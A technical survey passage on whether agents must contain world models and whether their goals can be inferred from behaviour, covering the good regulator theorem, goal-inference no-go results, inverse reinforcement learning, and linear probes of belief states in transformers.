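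The usual objection is that a function need not be much of a model. Suppose Ashby's table game had a fourth column that contained only *a*'s, the winning letter. R could win by choosing that column every time without looking at the row, and this constant response would also count as a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues raise this objection in *General agents contain world models* (2025). Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) adds that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so it has nothing to reconstruct. The entropy criterion also doesn't depend on which outcome occurs, so a player who always got a *b* would be as successful as one who always got an *a*. The title of Conant and Ashby's paper overstates the result, since they concede that some optimal regulators are not models, though they call these "unnecessarily complex". *What Does it Mean for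 a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) calls the theorem's premises very unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

In Wentworth's repair, the regulator receives some data, stores a summary, and only later learns which of many games it has to play. The theorem assumes that it plays every game as well as possible and stores as little information as it can while doing so. The set of games must also be rich enough that for any two different posteriors over the system's state, the best strategy differs in at least one game. The summary must then be equivalent to the posterior. The regulator would play some game suboptimally if data sets with different posteriors shared a summary, and it would store unneeded information if data sets with the same posterior had different summaries.

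This resembles the construction of causal states, with the posterior in place of predictions about the future. In the tiger problem, adding more possible games forces the agent to remember more. The original game needs only seven memory states. If someone might offer the agent a bet on the tiger's position at any odds, no two leads can share a state, so the agent has to keep the full count. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends part of this work to outcomes that also depend on chance.

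Control engineers have a related result, the *internal model principle*. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) states it for an environment that produces disturbances, a *plant* to be controlled, and a controller that observes the plant. If the whole system always ends up in a set of target states and stays there, and some further assumptions hold, then the controller contains a model of the environment. Baltieri and colleagues find one of these assumptions hard to motivate. A model here is a simplified copy that keeps in step with the original, as a two-state device might keep in step with the tape 0101….

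They prove that wherever such a model exists, there is also a consistent reading in terms of beliefs, with sets of possibilities in place of probabilities. These beliefs change over time, but the inputs don't affect them in any important way, whereas an agent in the tiger problem has to learn from what it hears.

### A version for agents that can't see everything

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement that the agent observe its whole environment. Both the agent and the environment are deterministic and change in discrete time steps. An outside observer picks a *good set* G of acceptable pairs of agent state and environment state. The agent is a good regulator if G has a nonempty subset R, called a *regulating set*, that the system can never leave once it is inside.

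For example, suppose a room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. After each step the thermostat reads "cold" at 19 degrees or below, "warm" at 22 or above, and "fine" in between. It switches the heater on at "cold" and off at "warm". The good set is every temperature from 19 to 22, with the heater on or off. The regulating set pairs "on" with 19, 20 and 21, and "off" with 20, 21 and 22.

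To turn the regulating set into beliefs, we list the temperatures that it pairs with each state of the thermostat:

| Thermostat | Temperatures it treats as possible | After "fine" | After the other possible reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 19, 20, 21 | 20 or 21, stays on | "Warm": 22, switches off |
| Off | 20, 21, 22 | 20 or 21, stays off | "Cold": 19, switches on |

Each belief is now a set of possibilities. After the reading "warm", an ideal reasoner would know that the room is at exactly 22 degrees, but the thermostat's next state stands for 20, 21 or 22. Virgo and colleagues allow this because their condition is looser than exact Bayesian updating and lets a reasoner forget. The new set must include every possibility that the old belief and the reading allow, but it may also include others.

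The proof starts with any pair of agent state and environment state in R. Saying that the system can't leave R means that the next pair is also in R. So if the current temperature is among the possibilities for the thermostat's state, the next temperature is among the possibilities for its next state, which is the condition for consistent beliefs. Saying that R lies inside G means that every temperature the agent treats as possible is acceptable, so from its point of view, the goal is always satisfied. An agent is therefore a good regulator exactly when an observer can read it as having consistent beliefs about its environment that always satisfy its goal.

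These beliefs are also true if the system starts in R, because the actual temperature is then always among the possibilities. But the theorem doesn't imply that they are the only beliefs an observer could attribute to the agent, or the most useful ones.

A regulator's beliefs need not ever change. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state and so always has the same belief about the door, even though its regulating set may be complicated. They contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. If the observer calls every possible pair good, any agent counts as a good regulator that treats everything as possible. Conant and Ashby had concluded that anyone who designs a regulator must start by building a model. Virgo and colleagues reject this because a designer can make a doorstop without a model of anything.

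### Recovering a world model from many goals

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind ask what follows if an agent can achieve many different goals in the same world. They assume that the world has finitely many states, that its transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) never change, and that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The agent always sees the current state, receives a goal as an extra input, and follows a deterministic policy.

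A goal is a list of subgoals to achieve in order, each immediately, at the next step or eventually. It may also be a choice between several such lists. The length of the longest list is the goal's *depth*. The agent's competence is a regret bound with a failure rate δ. For every goal up to depth n,

P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × the highest success probability that any policy could achieve.

Suppose we want to learn the probability p that action a leads from state s to state s′. We give the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

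- Start with action a. Then try a in state s a total of N times, and reach s′ at most k times.
- Start with a different action b. Then make the same N attempts, and reach s′ more than k times.

The agent's first action shows which bet it has chosen. If k is small, it should bet on more than k successes, and if k is large, on at most k. We raise k from 0 to N and note the value k* at which the agent switches. An optimal agent switches at the median number of successes, which is within 1 of Np, so k*/N estimates p.

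Suppose the action is pushing a stiff door that opens 30% of the time. With ten attempts, the probability of at most two successes is 0.38, and the probability of at most three is 0.65. An optimal agent therefore switches at k = 3, which gives the correct estimate of 0.3. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may switch anywhere from 2 to 4, so we learn only that the estimate will be between 0.2 and 0.4.

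N attempts correspond to a depth of n = 2N + 1, and the general guarantee is

|estimate − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For the door, this allows an error of 0.14 for an optimal agent and 0.20 for the weaker one. The allowed error shrinks towards zero as the depth grows, for any failure rate below 1. If an agent achieves long goals even half as often as an optimal agent, its policy must therefore encode accurate probabilities. Rare transitions are an exception in practice, because the agent can treat a probability of 0.001 as zero without much loss on goals of moderate depth.

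The result depends on the agent having long goals. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for immediate outcomes, its policy puts no useful limits on the transition probabilities. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

The method was tested in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, on agents trained with different amounts of random experience. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not guarantee that the recovered probabilities would be accurate. They were still accurate on average, and their error fell roughly as 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent's average regret stayed within 0.04. This suggests that good average performance may be enough to recover accurate probabilities, at least in small environments.

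The theorem assumes an agent competent at goals that nobody would normally want, such as making the door stay shut in at least eight of ten attempts. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) notes that general agents are not equally good at everything, and so certifies the agent's knowledge one transition at a time. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that randomise and can't see the whole state, and assumes less generality. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) requires only low average regret, and shows that agents with partial information need a memory that resembles a belief state. It also points out that no such theorem can guarantee that an agent distinguishes between states that its goals never test.

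The recovered model is a fixed table of transition probabilities. Because the agent sees the whole state, the original theorem doesn't involve a belief that changes with new evidence. Richens and colleagues stress that they prove only that the policy encodes the model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A lookup table that listed the right action for every history and goal would also meet the assumptions.

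### Internal states or behaviour

| Result | What it needs | What it delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Virgo and colleagues (2021) | The machine's internal transitions | A test for whether its states can carry given beliefs |
| Biehl and Virgo | Internal transitions and outputs | A test for a combination of beliefs and a goal |
| Conant and Ashby | Lowest possible entropy, no needless randomness, full view of the system | A function from the system's events to responses |
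| Wentworth | Optimal play in many games with minimal memory | A memory equivalent to the Bayesian posterior |
| Virgo and colleagues (2025) | The dynamics of agent and environment, and success at one goal | Beliefs about the environment, possibly trivial |
| Richens and colleagues | Near-optimal behaviour for many goals | Approximate transition probabilities |

The results that rule out trivial models all require success at many tasks. Someone who can inspect a machine but has seen it perform only one task can check whether a proposed reading of its states is coherent, but will usually find several coherent readings. An observer who can set the agent many goals doesn't need to look inside, but can learn about its beliefs only by assuming that it acts well on them. Richens and colleagues point out that if the agent is near-optimal according to its own model of the world rather than the true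 one, the same procedure recovers the agent's model, even if it is false.

In either case, the experimenter has to know the agent's goals. Of the two older problems that Richens and colleagues compare with their method, planning finds a policy from a world and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning seeks a goal from a world and a policy. Their method finds the world from a policy and its goals. If we know only the policy, we can often explain the same actions by assuming a different world and a different goal, as with the machine that opens the right door either to avoid the tiger or to find it.

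## Whether input-output behaviour reveals an agent's goals

Richens and colleagues can recover an agent's model of the world from its policy, but they have to know its goals first. Computational mechanics seems to offer a way to find those goals:

1. The epsilon-transducer of a policy captures all of the agent's behaviour.
2. An agent's goals show in its behaviour.
3. We can therefore read an agent's goals off its epsilon-transducer.

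The first premise holds for a stationary policy if we know how the agent would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. Nobody knows this about a real agent, but the main negative results would hold even if we did, so a shortage of data can't explain them.

The second premise is ambiguous. It may mean only that agents with the same beliefs and abilities tend to act differently if their goals differ. This is usually true, as with the two agents in the button example. But the argument depends on a stronger claim, that only one goal fits any given behaviour. Two goals that lead to the same behaviour also lead to the same epsilon-transducer, so nobody could tell from it which goal the agent has.

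### Three goals for one robot

Suppose a robot moves through a building. At every junction it sees a sign that points left or right, and it always turns right. Its epsilon-transducer has one state and stores no information.

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proposes a test for which goals fit a machine's input-output behaviour. Like Biehl and Virgo's work, it builds on Dennett's intentional stance, but its test uses only the machine's policy, not its internal states.

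The test relies on a *teleo-environment*, an imagined environment that takes the agent's action at each step and returns an observation and a success signal, which is either "success" or "nothing". The agent never sees the signal. A policy is optimal for a teleo-environment if no other policy has a higher probability of producing success at least once.

A teleo-environment therefore combines a belief about how the world responds with a goal. It need not resemble the agent's real surroundings, because the agent's beliefs may be false. The following three teleo-environments fit the robot, and in each, the signs point left or right at random.

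| Goal | What the robot believes | Other policies that do as well |
|---|---|---|
| Find a charger | Each right turn reaches a charger with probability 1/4. A left turn leads outdoors, with no chargers and no way back. | None |
| Leave the building | The exit comes after ten right turns in a row. A left turn before then leads to a dead end. | Any that begin with ten right turns |
| Have it rain tomorrow | It will rain with probability 1/2, whatever the robot does. | All |

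We can't find out which of these goals the robot has by showing it more signs. If a sign points left and the robot turns right, it may still want the charger and regard the signs as worthless. Its policy already specifies how it responds to every sequence of signs, and all three goals fit that policy.

### Why every policy fits some goal

Any policy is consistent with the goal of having it rain, because the robot's actions don't affect whether it rains. McGregor and colleagues give an even simpler case, the "doom" environment, in which success never occurs. Every policy has a success probability of zero, so every policy is optimal.

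We might exclude such trivial goals by requiring that the agent's policy be the only optimal one. McGregor and colleagues prove that a policy meets this requirement for some teleo-environment if and only if it is deterministic.

The proof that every deterministic policy qualifies uses a teleo-environment that compares the agent's actions with that policy. As long as every action has matched, each step brings success with probability 3/4, and the observation is random. After a single mismatch, success never occurs again.

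An agent that follows the policy has a probability of (1/4)ⁿ of not having succeeded after n steps, so it eventually succeeds with probability 1. Any other policy has some chance of departing from this one after some finite history. The agent may not have succeeded by then, in which case it no longer can, so its overall probability of success is below 1.

Suppose a second robot turns left at its third junction if the first two signs both pointed left, and otherwise behaves like the first robot. The first two signs both point left with probability 1/4. The agent and the environment produce their symbols at the same moment, so the robot still has three chances of success before it forfeits the rest. It misses all three with probability 1/64. The second robot fails with probability 1/4 × 1/64 = 1/256, while the first robot never fails. The 3/4 is arbitrary, and any probability strictly between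 0 and 1 would work. The charger example uses much the same construction, with a probability of 1/4 and a more natural description.

For the converse, suppose a robot turns right at the first junction with probability 0.7 and always turns right after that. Its probability of success is

0.7 × P(success if it starts right) + 0.3 × P(success if it starts left).

The random policy's score is an average of the two deterministic policies' scores, so at least one of them must do as well as the random policy. The random policy therefore can't be the only optimal one. McGregor and colleagues show that we can split any random policy into others in this way.

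By this standard, a clock qualifies as an agent and a tossed coin doesn't. McGregor and colleagues call the result a no-go theorem because it undermines the hope of recognising goal-directed systems by some special feature of their behaviour. They doubt it would ever be useful to explain a real agent as believing that it must act exactly as it does, but they acknowledge that their framework can't rank this explanation below a better one. Kosoy's semi-instrumental rewards had the same weakness, since one of them simply rewards the agent for following its policy.

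The theorem also contrasts with classical decision theory, where one can represent an agent's preferences between lotteries by a utility function that is unique apart from its zero and unit. The classical theorems start from known preferences, whereas McGregor and colleagues start from behaviour, and goals that fit the same behaviour can have very little in common.

### Updating beliefs when only one success counts

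An agent's policy for the future depends on what it has done and seen, so the beliefs we attribute to it must change too. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, the rest of the policy remains optimal for an updated teleo-environment. The update conditions on the agent's action and observation, as in ordinary Bayesian reasoning, and also on the agent not having succeeded yet, even though the agent can't see the success signal and may have succeeded already.

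Suppose an agent needs to succeed only once, and a second success is worth nothing. At the first step, it succeeds with probability 0.9 and enters room X, and otherwise fails and enters room Y. The rooms look the same to the agent. In X, action A would bring another success, while in Y, action B would bring the first. If the agent chooses A, its overall probability of success is 0.9, and if it chooses B, it is 1. The agent should therefore act as if it were certain of being in Y, even though Bayes' rule implies that it is probably in X.

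The proof follows Bellman's principle from dynamic programming. If some other way of continuing did better in the updated environment, the agent could switch to it after that history and leave the rest of its policy unchanged. This would raise its original probability of success, contradicting the assumption that it was already as high as possible.

We can also keep the ordinary Bayesian update if we change the imagined environment so that the agent can succeed at most once. This doesn't affect any policy's chance of succeeding at least once. We would then say that the agent gives room X a probability of 0.9 but sees nothing to gain there. So the choice of B fits both an agent that is certain it is in Y and one that thinks it is probably in X. We therefore can't determine either this belief or the goal from the policy.

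### A driver without memory

The theorem about deterministic policies compares the agent with every possible policy, including those that need unlimited memory. McGregor and colleagues use a version of the *absent-minded driver*, a classic problem from game theory, to show what can change when memory is limited. A motorway has infinitely many identical exits, and the driver wants to take the second. The driver has no memory, so they can't tell how many exits have gone by.

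A driver who always exits leaves too early, and one who never exits fails too. If the driver exits with probability p each time, the probability of success is

(1 − p) × p,

which is highest at p = 1/2, where it is 1/4. So the best policy without memory is to toss a fair coin at every exit, and no other memoryless policy does as well. The averaging argument fails here because the coin-tosser isn't a mixture of the two deterministic drivers. To mix them, the driver would have to pick one at the start and remember the choice.

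The belief update fails as well. Once the driver has passed the first exit, the updated problem is to take the next one, and the best memoryless policy for that problem is to always exit. But the driver still exits only half the time. The update does work for some limited sets of policies. It works whenever following one permitted policy and switching to another after a particular history is itself a permitted policy. A driver without memory can't switch this way, because the driver would have to remember the history.

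The coin-tosser's epsilon-transducer has one state, so it is equally consistent with a driver who has no memory and wants the second exit, and with one who has a perfect memory and doesn't care where to turn off.

### Goals and errors

McGregor and colleagues let the agent's beliefs vary but assume that it acts optimally on them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, instead assume that the environment is known and let the agent's rationality vary. They study *inverse reinforcement learning*, a set of methods for inferring what people want from what they do. Most of these methods assume that people choose well, apart from random mistakes. But people also make systematic mistakes, and if a method treats these as preferences, it will infer the wrong goals.

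Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a *reward* R and a *planner* p. The planner is a function that turns any reward into a policy, and it contains all the person's skill and biases. A pair (p, R) fits an observed policy π if p(R) = π. Every reward is part of some pair that fits, because we can pair it with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π.

One would normally deal with such freedom by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and they find that this doesn't help. For the robot, three of the simplest pairs are:

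| Planner | Reward for turning right | Reward for turning left |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the reward and turn right | 0 | 0 |
| Take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 |
| Take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 |

The same three constructions work for any deterministic policy. Applying a planner to a reward is simple, so a short addition turns a program for any fitting pair into a program for the policy. No fitting pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy. A short addition also turns a program for the policy into a program for any of the three pairs, so all three are nearly as simple as a fitting pair can be.

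They argue, without a full proof, that a realistic description of a person is much longer. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A realistic planner would have to include the size of this effect for each kind of good, since it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. What people consider a mistake also varies between cultures, and even within one person from one occasion to another. A description that specifies all of this contains information that the policy doesn't.

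Even if we could exclude the three simple pairs, a reversed version of the true pair would remain. Suppose a person wants R and pursues it with planner p. We get the same policy if we replace R with −R and p with a planner that first reverses the sign of any reward it receives, because the two reversals cancel. The program is hardly any longer, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a fairly competent person from one who wants the opposite and fails at it just as systematically.

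The argument depends on the programming language being a reasonable one. Someone could design a language in which the correct pair has the shortest program, but they would first have to know which pair was correct. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that counting a program's running time as part of its complexity doesn't help.

They conclude that inferring a person's goals from behaviour requires *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. People often agree about what others want, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Without any, a machine trying to serve a person can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

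Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that looking inside an agent might help reveal its goals. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob, who has been playing very confidently. She holds a full house, which only one possible hand can beat, and she calls. She may want to win money, having worked out from the cards that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, having concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. She calls in both cases, but her algorithm uses the cards in the first and Bob's behaviour in the second. We could tell the two algorithms apart by reading the program if we knew what its variables stood for.

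The epsilon-transducer leaves out evidence about how an agent works internally. Two algorithms that respond in the same way to every input have the same causal states, even if their internal workings differ. Inspecting an agent's internal states also requires assumptions, since Virgo and colleagues found that a single set of internal states usually allows several coherent interpretations.

### Comparing goals with mechanisms

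A goal can be a much shorter explanation of behaviour than a mechanism. One example in *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) is the neural network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo. Its mechanical description would be mostly a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short. For a falling stone, the mechanical explanation is better, because a desire to reach the ground wouldn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the set point" are about equally simple.

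They turn this comparison into a calculation. An *agent* in their sense is a system that we describe by what it optimises, and a *device* is one that we describe by its responses to inputs. They start with even odds between the two and apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent | actions) = P(actions | agent) / [P(actions | agent) + P(actions | device)].

Each probability on the right is an average over many possible agents or devices. Orseau and colleagues tried the method on an object that moves through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. If the object is a device, it chooses each move based on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which gives 24 possible situations. If it is an agent, it knows the map and wants to reach one of the four balloons. An agent usually takes a best step towards its balloon, and the method treats all error rates as equally likely in advance.

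| Path | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | Device | 300 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 900 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 were enough | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| Turning whenever a wall is in front | Device | More than 10 million to 1 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | Agent, if its goal can change | 700 trillion to 1 |
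| Random moves for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The method can detect a goal even when the agent makes mistakes. The route to the blue balloon was long, but the balloon was so hard to reach that even a poor route was strong evidence of a goal. In an open room, the robot that always turns right would walk in circles, and the method would presumably class it as a device.

The answers depend heavily on which explanations are considered. If an agent must keep the same goal throughout, the path that changes direction favours a device by about a trillion to one. If the possible goals included "follow exactly this path", the agent explanation would fit any path perfectly. The test is informative because it limits the goals to a short list of balloons and assumes that agents know the map and mostly move well.

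Orseau and colleagues also consider much larger lists. If a device can be any computer program, some devices contain an agent and its goal. Describing an agent as a device then takes at most a fixed number of extra bits, so the difference between agents and devices shrinks. They suggest giving less weight to slow programs, but this might make everything look like an agent, so they would also give less weight to complicated goals. They accept that the result is a subjective probability that depends on the observer's background knowledge. McGregor and colleagues regard their own theorem as a challenge for this approach.

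The number of causal states wouldn't be a good substitute for these lists because it has little to do with the length of a description, as the perfect-square example showed.

### Changing the environment

In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer can also watch the same agent in several environments. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first set aside ambiguities that no experiment could remove. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, never changes which policy is best. Any behaviour is also consistent with an agent that finds every state equally rewarding, so observations can never rule out this explanation.

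The right experiment resolves other ambiguities. In one maze, the agent always takes a shortest path to cell x. It may care only about x, or it may also like cell y a little and pass through it when doing so adds no steps. The experimenter can find out by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y instead when x is at least eleven steps away and y is at most four, we know that it likes y, and we learn something about how much.

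If the experimenter can choose any transition probabilities, a simple procedure recovers the whole reward function:

1. Let the agent choose between pairs of states in which to stay forever. Keep the preferred state from each pair and repeat until one is left, which is the best state. Find the worst state in the same way.
2. In every other state s, let the agent choose between staying there and taking a gamble, which leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α.
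3. Adjust α until the agent is indifferent. The reward of s is then α × (lowest reward) + (1 − α) × (highest reward).

Each environment can test many states at once, and each new environment halves the remaining range for every α. For 100 states, seven environments are enough to find the best state, seven more to find the worst, and another seven to determine all the other rewards to within 1% of the range.

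Real experimenters have less freedom. Amin and Singh also simulated one who could only place walls in a ten-by-ten grid, where one cell had a reward of 10 and five had a reward of 1. They tried about a hundred single mazes with ten settings of a standard method. Even in the best case, the largest error in the estimated rewards averaged more than 5, so they recommend using several mazes. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks to identify rewards, with the aim of acting well in new tasks.

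Methods that infer an agent's goals from its behaviour in several environments assume that the agent knows each new environment, acts optimally in it and always has the same reward function. If an agent can see the layout of a maze, its complete policy already includes what it would do in every maze we could show it, so testing it in more mazes adds nothing to its epsilon-transducer. These methods can infer more about the agent's goals than the epsilon-transducer alone allows because they assume that an agent in a maze believes it is in that maze, which links its inputs to its beliefs.

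If we move the charger to the left and the robot still turns right, we would infer from Amin and Singh's method that the robot doesn't want the charger. But the robot may not have noticed the change, or its steering may be broken. Armstrong and Mindermann stress that more experiments may never resolve the ambiguity between goals and errors, because an agent can make systematic mistakes in every environment.

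### Allowing for limited abilities

Some apparent errors may be the best that an agent can do with limited memory or time. In a single game of the tiger problem, for example, the best policy is to wait until one door has a lead of three reports. Opening a door at a lead of two would be optimal if the agent lost 30 points instead of 100 for meeting the tiger. But an agent that loses 100 points would also open a door at a lead of two if it couldn't count any higher. If we ignore the memory limit, we will underestimate the agent's penalty for meeting the tiger.

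McGregor and colleagues suspect that bounded rationality may explain why some goals describe an agent better than others, though they have only begun to study it. Their framework defines an optimal policy as the best in a specified set of policies the agent could follow, so the choice of set determines which goals fit. Every goal fits if the set contains only the observed policy, while including every policy makes the effects of a poor memory look like unusual preferences.

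We would therefore need separate evidence of the agent's limits. The epsilon-transducer doesn't provide it, because an agent may have much more memory than its behaviour requires. For people, one could treat biases as efficient shortcuts that evolved in an ancestral environment. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this seems extremely difficult in practice, and that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, an assumption they firmly reject.

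### Scoring candidate goals

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, don't try to find an agent's one true goal. They ask how well a given goal predicts its behaviour. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, compares the agent with imaginary agents that pursue the goal with different degrees of competence. For each level of expected utility that is possible, they take the most random policy that reaches it. With a single decision d in situation s, these policies have the form

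π(d | s) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of d in s),

where β measures competence. At β = 0 the choice is completely random, and as β grows it approaches the best action. The score is the average log-probability that the best-fitting of these policies gives to the agent's actions, minus the average log-probability that random guessing would give them.

In their example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right and moves towards it 80% of the time. With natural logarithms, the best-fitting policy has an average log-probability of −0.50 and random guessing has −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

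The measure excludes some trivial goals. An agent always scores zero for a goal it can't influence, such as rain. MacDermott and colleagues also exclude goals about the system's own actions, since otherwise the goal "turn right" would explain the robot's behaviour perfectly.

The score doesn't distinguish between pursuing a goal and avoiding it. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese is just as useful for predicting its behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give a negative score to any agent that does worse than random. The two mice would then score differently, but concluding that they have different goals requires assuming that the mouse that runs away isn't trying and failing to reach the cheese.

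The score also depends on the causal model. The robot has the maximum score of 0.69 for reaching the charger if the charger is always on the right, but a score of zero if the charger is on the left 50% of the time. If the charger and a window are both always on the right, the robot has the maximum score for reaching each of them.

If an agent's goal is unknown, the researcher has to choose a class of utility functions and use the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour. The measure can compare the candidates and may show that none of them predicts much, but it can't rule out that a goal outside the class would do better.

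### Dispositions and preferences

An epsilon-transducer exactly describes an agent's *dispositions*, the probabilities of its actions after every possible history of inputs and outputs. A goal is a ranking of outcomes. To infer that ranking from dispositions, we also need to know what the agent expects each action to lead to and how reliably it chooses what it prefers.

In the button example, the table of probabilities for pressing therefore doesn't show whether the agent likes 0s. Suppose the agent presses after every 1. If it knows what the button does, it likes 0s. But if it is convinced that pressing makes a 1 more likely, and regards every 0 that follows as bad luck, it likes 1s. The table is the same in both cases.

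The epsilon-transducer is the smallest exact predictor, but it narrows down an agent's goals no further than a larger transducer for the same policy. Both give the same probabilities for every action, so both are compatible with the same goals.

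## Networks trained to predict interacting agents

The theorems about beliefs and causal states describe ideal observers that already know the rules governing what they observe, whereas a neural network has to learn those rules from examples. Researchers have begun to test whether a network trained on the joint record of several interacting agents tracks each agent separately, as an ideal observer could. Because the researchers design the agents, as transducers, they can calculate the correct belief after every exchange and compare it with the network's internal activity.

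### Reading a belief out of a network

In 2024, Shai and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next symbol from hidden Markov models. The layers of a transformer read from and write to a shared list of numbers, the *residual stream*. To look for beliefs there, they used a *linear probe*. For each context, they recorded the activations a and calculated the belief b that follows from Bayes' rule. They then chose a matrix W and a vector c to make the formula

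b ≈ Wa + c

as accurate as possible. If the formula also works for contexts left out of the fitting, the activations contain the belief in a form that multiplication and addition can extract. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), which concerns transformers in games of chance, gives a reason to expect such a simple form. Predictions are linear in the belief, so a network that stores the belief linearly can easily turn it into a prediction.

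The main test used the Mess3 process, which has three hidden states and three symbols. A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs an observer of Mess3 can reach form a fractal. The probe recovered the same fractal from a plane in the 64-dimensional residual stream. The fractal still appeared when Shai and colleagues fitted the probe to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the contexts, the probe put every point near the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artefact of the fitting.

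In Mess3, however, the next-symbol probabilities determine the belief, so the probe might have found only the network's next prediction. Shai and colleagues therefore also used a process that emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ. Many of its 36 beliefs give the same odds for the next symbol. The distances between beliefs in the network matched the distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched the distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). R² is the share of the variation that a fit reproduces, so 1 is a perfect fit. This time the beliefs were spread over several layers, and the last layer alone did not contain them.

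A transformer can't apply Bayes' rule one symbol at a time, as is usual, because its attention layers process all positions at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* that the attention layer of a one-layer transformer starts from the long-run probabilities of the hidden states and adds a separate correction for each past symbol, with smaller corrections for older symbols. This produces a different fractal from the one Bayes' rule gives, and the rest of the network then transforms it into the correct one.

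In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent sources into a single stream with 432 possible tokens. A joint belief about all five varies in 242 dimensions, but five separate beliefs need only 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activations. When random tokens replaced some of the real ones, separate beliefs were no longer enough for the best predictions. The networks still settled near 10 dimensions early in training, then expanded if the noise was strong enough. They also learned separate beliefs when the sources formed a chain in which each source influenced only the ones after it.

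### One belief for each agent

Ehrlich and colleagues extended this work to agents that respond to each other. Suppose agent T emits a symbol y after each symbol x from agent U, and U then replies with the next x. An outsider sees both symbols but neither agent's memory.

If the outsider's beliefs about the two memories are independent at the start, they stay independent. After seeing x and y, the outsider updates the belief about T with T's matrix for that input and output, and the belief about U with U's matrix. T's reply is evidence only about T, because the outsider also saw what T was replying to. Without independence at the start, evidence about one memory could also be evidence about the other. For example, if two card players have agreed on a secret code, learning one player's code also reveals the other's.

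Separate beliefs about the two agents take fewer numbers to store than one joint belief. A belief about n states takes n − 1 numbers, because the probabilities add up to 1. In the main experiment, T has three memory states. U has two, but it has also chosen its next symbol, which the outsider hasn't seen yet. There are two possible symbols, so the belief about U must cover four combinations of memory state and symbol. A joint belief about both agents covers 3 × 4 = 12 combinations and takes 11 numbers, while two separate beliefs take 2 + 3 = 5. As with the modules of a large transducer, the difference grows quickly with the number of parts.

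Each belief depends only on its own agent's rule and the symbols exchanged, so an ideal observer could keep using the same update for T if a different partner replaced U.

Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that one can write *any* joint process of two sequences as two transducers in a loop. The proof uses the same product of two factors as for an agent and its environment. One transducer produces y given the past, and the other produces x given the past and y. Neither depends on future symbols, so both are valid transducers. However, they may need unlimited memory, in which case splitting the process saves nothing.

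### Two agents in a loop

T was a version of Mess3 with two settings, and U's latest symbol determined which one applied. In one setting, T stayed in its state 90% of the time and emitted that state's symbol 85% of the time. In the other, these figures were 70% and 60%. U had two states and three settings, and T's latest symbol determined which setting applied. Neither agent had a goal or learned anything.

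Ehrlich and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with a 120-dimensional residual stream to predict the next pair of symbols in sequences of eight pairs. By the end of training, its predictions were almost as good as those of an ideal observer. The researchers then fitted a linear probe for each agent's belief on 80% of a new batch of sequences and tested it on the other 20%. By step 50,000, R² was at least 0.992 for both agents.

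This number is less impressive than it looks because, when the two agents swapped roles, R² was already at least 0.83 before training. An untrained network still passes the latest symbols along, and those probably determine much of the belief in such short sequences. Training reduced the probes' error by a factor of 40 to 280, which is stronger evidence. Probes for beliefs from other, shuffled sequences failed completely throughout, and probes for the belief two steps earlier did worse than those for the current belief.

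### Replacing one agent's belief

A probe can find information that a network contains but doesn't use. Ehrlich and colleagues therefore changed the network's representation of one agent and checked whether its predictions changed accordingly:

1. They fitted a formula that predicts the activations from the two beliefs, the reverse of a probe.
2. They took a different belief about one agent from another sequence, and used the formula to calculate how the activations should change.
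3. They added this change to the last layer's activations and let the network make its prediction.
4. They compared the result with the ideal prediction for the new belief about one agent and the old belief about the other.

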